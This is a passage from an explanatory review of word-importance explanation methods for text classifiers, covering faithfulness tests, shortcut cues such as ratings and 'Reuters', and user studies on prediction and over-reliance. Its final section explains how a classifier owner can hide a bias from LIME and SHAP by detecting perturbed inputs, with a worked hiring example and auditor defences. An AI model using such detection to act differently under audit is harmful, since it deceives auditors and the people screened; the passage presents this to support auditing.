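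After the correction, every method beat random scores on average sufficiency, on both a Llama and a Mistral model. The results for comprehensiveness were much worse. On SST-2, random scores beat all eight methods on one model, and on the other only the researchers' own gradient method beat them, by 0.315 to 0.312. Huang and Chan also found that methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. They can't tell whether this is because the models need context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

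The eight methods include neither LIME nor SHAP. One of them, ReAGent, is model-agnostic, but the researchers ran it with reduced settings to save computation. The test removes a token by setting its vector to zero, which gives the model an unfamiliar input.

### Searching for the deletion order

*EvoDropX* (2026) presents a method that searches directly for the deletion order with the best score. The score, called symmetric relevance gain, is the area under the curve when the least important words are deleted first minus the area when the most important words are deleted first. For the toy classifier, sorting by Shapley value gives 0.82 − 0.30 = 0.52, the highest possible score. A 20-word text has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, too many to test, so the method uses an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with lists of moves, such as shifting the fifth word back two places. Over many generations,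 it combines and mutates the lists that lead to the best orders.

The experiments covered BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on three sentiment datasets, with 80 positive texts for each combination. EvoDropX had the highest gain every time. With RoBERTa on IMDb, its gain was 0.83, compared with 0.68 for LIME and 0.58 for SHAP. With BERT on SST-2, it changed the label after 5.1 deletions on average, compared with 11.7 for LIME.

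A method that maximises a score should win a comparison based on that score, so winning is not independent evidence that its explanations are more faithful. The comparison does show that LIME and SHAP are far from finding the most damaging deletion order.

EvoDropX often gives high ranks to pronouns and prepositions as well as to words such as "wonderful". The paper presents this as evidence that the classifier relies on sentence structure, but the search may instead be finding fragments to which the classifier responds erratically. Hase and colleagues' search for the most damaging words seems to have done this, since it found much smaller effects in models trained on shortened texts. Running EvoDropX on a classifier trained this way would help decide between the two explanations.

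A good deletion order also doesn't guarantee good scores. EvoDropX divides each drop in probability equally among all the words removed so far. For the toy classifier's best order, this gives +0.40 to "superb", −0.10 to "The" and −0.13 to "dull". The scores for "The" and "dull" are almost equal, although deleting "dull" from the full text changes the probability about ten times as much as deleting "The" does.

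The order is more useful than these scores to a moderator who wants to know how few deletions would get a message past a filter. The classifier's output is measured at each step, so the order shows that a certain number of deletions is enough, although fewer may also work. The moderator would have to repeat the search with actual deletions, because EvoDropX sets word vectors to zero, which nobody can do by editing a message.

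## What people have found and decided with importance scores

Developers often use importance scores to look for faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. In the best-known case, from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. But for one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism class.

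The classifier was a support vector machine that ignores word order, not a Transformer, but any model trained on these posts could learn the same cue. To check how much the cue mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject and used them to compare the original classifier with one trained without many of the misleading words.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
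|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the newsgroup test would have chosen the worse classifier. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning could also do the cleaning by reading LIME's explanations of ten posts at a time and marking words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

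### Written ratings in film reviews

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, found a similar cue in a Transformer. Their classifier, based on RoBERTa-large, labelled 95.9% of IMDb reviews correctly. MiCE searches for a small edit that changes the classifier's label. It uses gradients to choose which words to mask, then has a language model fill the gaps to suit the opposite label. It doesn't give the user a score for each word.

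In one enthusiastic review, MiCE replaced "7/10" with "4/10", and the label changed from positive to negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5% of the words. Relative to how often they normally occur, the tokens MiCE removed most were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when the target label was negative, and "4/10" when it was positive.

These edits are direct evidence, because each one changed the label. But the 902 reviews are only 18% of the sample, and the researchers selected them because a small edit changed their labels. A rating is also good evidence of the reviewer's opinion, so relying on it is a fault mainly if the classifier has to handle texts without ratings.

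Importance methods can score such a cue differently. For a review ending in "Rating: 4/10", the white-box method that Eshuijs and colleagues built for GPT-2 scored "10" highest, while LIME scored "vampire" highest. A developer could test whether the rating affects the prediction by changing it to 8/10 and running the classifier again.

### Averaging scores over a dataset

Reading explanations one at a time is slow, so developers often combine the scores from many texts into one list. The result depends on how they combine them. The table shows invented scores for four words in 10,000 reviews.

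| Word | Reviews with the word | Score in those reviews | Sum of absolute scores | Average absolute score | Average signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9,900 | +0.05 in half, −0.05 in half | 495 | 0.05 | 0 |
| superb | 400 | +1.5 in 300, −1.5 in 100 | 600 | 1.5 | +0.75 |
| 7/10 | 100 | +2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| a misspelt name | 1 | +2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +2.5 |

The sum favours frequent words and ranks "the" above "7/10". The average over the reviews that contain a word favours rare words, so the misspelt name ranks first because of a single score, which may be noisy. The signed average doesn't show how a word's score varies with context. "Superb" averages +0.75 but doesn't have that score in any review, and it might count against a positive label in phrases such as "far from superb".

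Ribeiro and colleagues take the square root of the sum of each word's absolute scores, which keeps the words in the same order but reduces the advantage of frequent ones. They use the result to decide which texts a person should read. The program picks texts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet shown. Crowd workers who saw texts chosen this way picked the better newsgroup classifier more often than those who saw random texts. Readers also see each word in the context of its sentence.

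A minimum count deals with rare words. Ross and colleagues, for instance, left out tokens that occurred fewer than ten times.

### Confirming a cue by changing the data

A high average score is only a reason to suspect that a model relies on a cue. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) followed up such a suspicion by retraining the model. They fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a BERT model for medical text, on notes from 1,956 spine operations to predict which patients would go home the next day. The word "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the tokens with the highest SHAP scores. The model's predictions were partly based on the staff's plans rather than the patient's condition.

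The researchers masked tokens in the training notes that had among the highest mean absolute SHAP values and were also on a list of discharge-related terms. They trained the same model again on the masked notes and tested both versions on unaltered notes. The model trained on masked notes made more cautious predictions, and its probabilities matched the actual outcomes better. It was not consistently better at distinguishing patients who went home the next day from those who did not, and it correctly identified fewer of those who did.

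This supports the SHAP finding, since the test notes still contained the discharge terms and only the training had changed. It doesn't show how much SHAP contributed, because the researchers didn't train a model with the whole list masked. How they selected notes may also have created part of the cue. For patients who left after one day, they kept notes from the day before discharge, but for longer stays they excluded notes from that day onwards. Cho and colleagues accept that some of the masked language may reflect legitimate planning.

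Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested suspected cues by editing texts instead of retraining. In MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but a model trained on MNLI may not rely on that cue. The researchers had a language model rewrite texts to remove each cue while preserving their meaning, then measured how the classifier's probabilities changed. They confirmed nine of ten cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data.

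They confirmed no cues for sentiment classifiers. This doesn't contradict the finding about ratings, because their program tests only patterns that a language model has proposed. Importance scores could supply other patterns to test in the same way.

Removing the highest-ranked words does not always solve the problem. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles come from one news agency. The name "Reuters" occurs in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so any reasonable importance method should find it. But removing the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles lowered a linear classifier's F1 score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left it at 0.926.

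The remaining evidence was house style, with many words each contributing a little. DistilBERT learned this style even better than the linear model, scoring 0.9993, but its score fell more when the topics changed. On a separate collection of fact-checked claims, all the models Verma tested performed close to chance. Someone reading a short list of important words would have seen the agency's name but would not have learned that the classifier could not recognise false news.

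### Predicting what a classifier will do

If importance scores help people understand a classifier, they should help them predict its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. In one task, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's labels for new ones, then saw explanations of the same 16 examples and predicted again. In the other task, they predicted how the model would label an altered version of a text, first without and then with an explanation of the original. The researchers included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions so that knowing the true label would not help.

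The table gives the change in the students' accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The text model was an LSTM that classified sentences from film reviews, and the tabular model predicted people's income.

| Data | Accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.7% | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Tables | 70.7% | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |

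LIME clearly helped only with tables. Even that result needs some caution, because the study ran ten tests, covering five methods on two kinds of data. If no method had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would still appear about 13% of the time. For text, the interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

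One failure shows why word scores can be uninformative. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME's surrogate had an intercept of 0.91, and none of its five words had a weight above 0.04 in absolute value. These values suggested the label would stay positive after almost any change, but it became negative when the researchers replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human".

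Some newer studies replace the participants with language models, which are cheaper. The title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states the main problem: "LLM simulators can bypass explanations". A language model may predict a sentiment label correctly from the review alone, whatever the explanation contains.

### Editing reviews to change BERT's label

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues asked 173 participants, recruited online, to guess whether a BERT classifier would label each hotel review genuine or fake. Participants then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience it described, and they saw the classifier's new output after every edit. The classifier was 89.8% accurate, compared with about 60% for people. Highlighted words were available for the 20 training reviews but not for the 10 test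 reviews, which measured what participants had learned.

Two groups saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. For two others, the researchers trained a logistic regression to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. One of these groups saw highlights based on the regression's weights, and the other saw those highlights plus a list of the 20 strongest words for each class. The table compares each group's test results with those of a group that had no explanations, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

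| Explanation during training | Reviews whose label changed | Reduction in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
| Integrated gradients | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| Weights of the imitation | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| Weights and word list | +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

Only the group with the word list clearly did better than the group without explanations, changing the label of 32% of the reviews compared with 12%. The list is a model-agnostic explanation, since the researchers needed only BERT's outputs to produce it. It probably worked because it described patterns in the classifier's predictions across many reviews, which participants could apply to a new one. No explanation significantly improved participants' guesses about the label.

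People did pay attention to LIME's highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of the first substitutions changed one of the 20% most strongly highlighted words, compared with about 20% for random edits. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation. Highlights can therefore direct people's attention without helping them change the output.

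### Trust and reliance

Explanations can also change how much people trust a model, and sometimes they should lower that trust. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students an image classifier they had deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The loss of trust was justified, but the study did not include a sound classifier, so it can't show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones.

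People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its usefulness. In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME received the highest average rating of the five methods on text, 4.8 out of 7, although it had hardly improved predictions. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings may have had no connection with accuracy. Plausibility is also a poor substitute for faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between an explanation's overlap with human markings and its win rate against random tokens, although their samples were too small to rule out a weak one.

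Good decisions depend on people following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a way to measure this by recording a person's decision before and after they see the model's advice. Over-reliance means changing a correct decision after receiving wrong advice. If the first decision already agrees with the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it.

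*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, used a simpler measure, how often people were wrong when the AI was wrong. People who received AI suggestions made more of these errors than people who received none. Adding written reasons increased the errors further (p = 0.004), while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect (p = 0.48). Highlights may be less persuasive than written reasons, but they didn't protect people from bad advice either. This result is about highlighting as a form of presentation and may not apply to LIME or SHAP scores.

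### Classifiers built to deceive

Everything above assumes the classifier's owner is not trying to mislead anyone. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that an owner can hide a bias from both LIME and SHAP. The owner can train a detector to recognise the altered inputs these methods use, then apply a harmless rule to those inputs and a biased rule to real ones. They tested this on tabular data, including records of criminal defendants, but missing words and mask tokens in text are also easy to detect.

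Suppose that a company screens job applications of 20 different words. An application normally has log odds of 2 in favour of an interview if it contains "experienced" and 0 if it doesn't. But any complete application from someone called Maria gets −2. If the detector recognises every shortened text, the methods give these scores for Maria's application, which contains "experienced":

| Method | "Maria" | "experienced" | Each other word |
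|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit to shortened texts, as in LIME | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | −0.2 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Leave-one-out | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Replacing the word with a natural alternative | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The linear fit misses the bias completely because the biased rule never applies to a shortened text. The Shapley values must add up to the real output of −2, so they include the bias, but they divide it equally among all 20 words, giving "Maria" the same score as "the". Only the last row identifies the name, because an application from "Martin" is still complete and the detector treats it like any other complete application.

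The best defence is therefore to test with realistic inputs, such as pairs of complete applications that differ only in the name. Fluent replacements, like those in MiCE and LIME-LLM, also make test inputs harder to detect. An auditor can also compare the surrogate's prediction for the original text with the classifier's. Here the linear fit predicts +2 and the classifier gives −2, a clear warning that the explanation doesn't describe how the classifier treats this application. Leave-one-out scores that are large for almost every word are equally suspicious.

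None of these checks is certain to work against a determined owner. A company could recognise an audit when many similar applications suddenly arrive, or give auditors access to a different model from the one it uses. An auditor who can inspect the deployed system and its records of past decisions is harder to deceive than one who can only submit texts.
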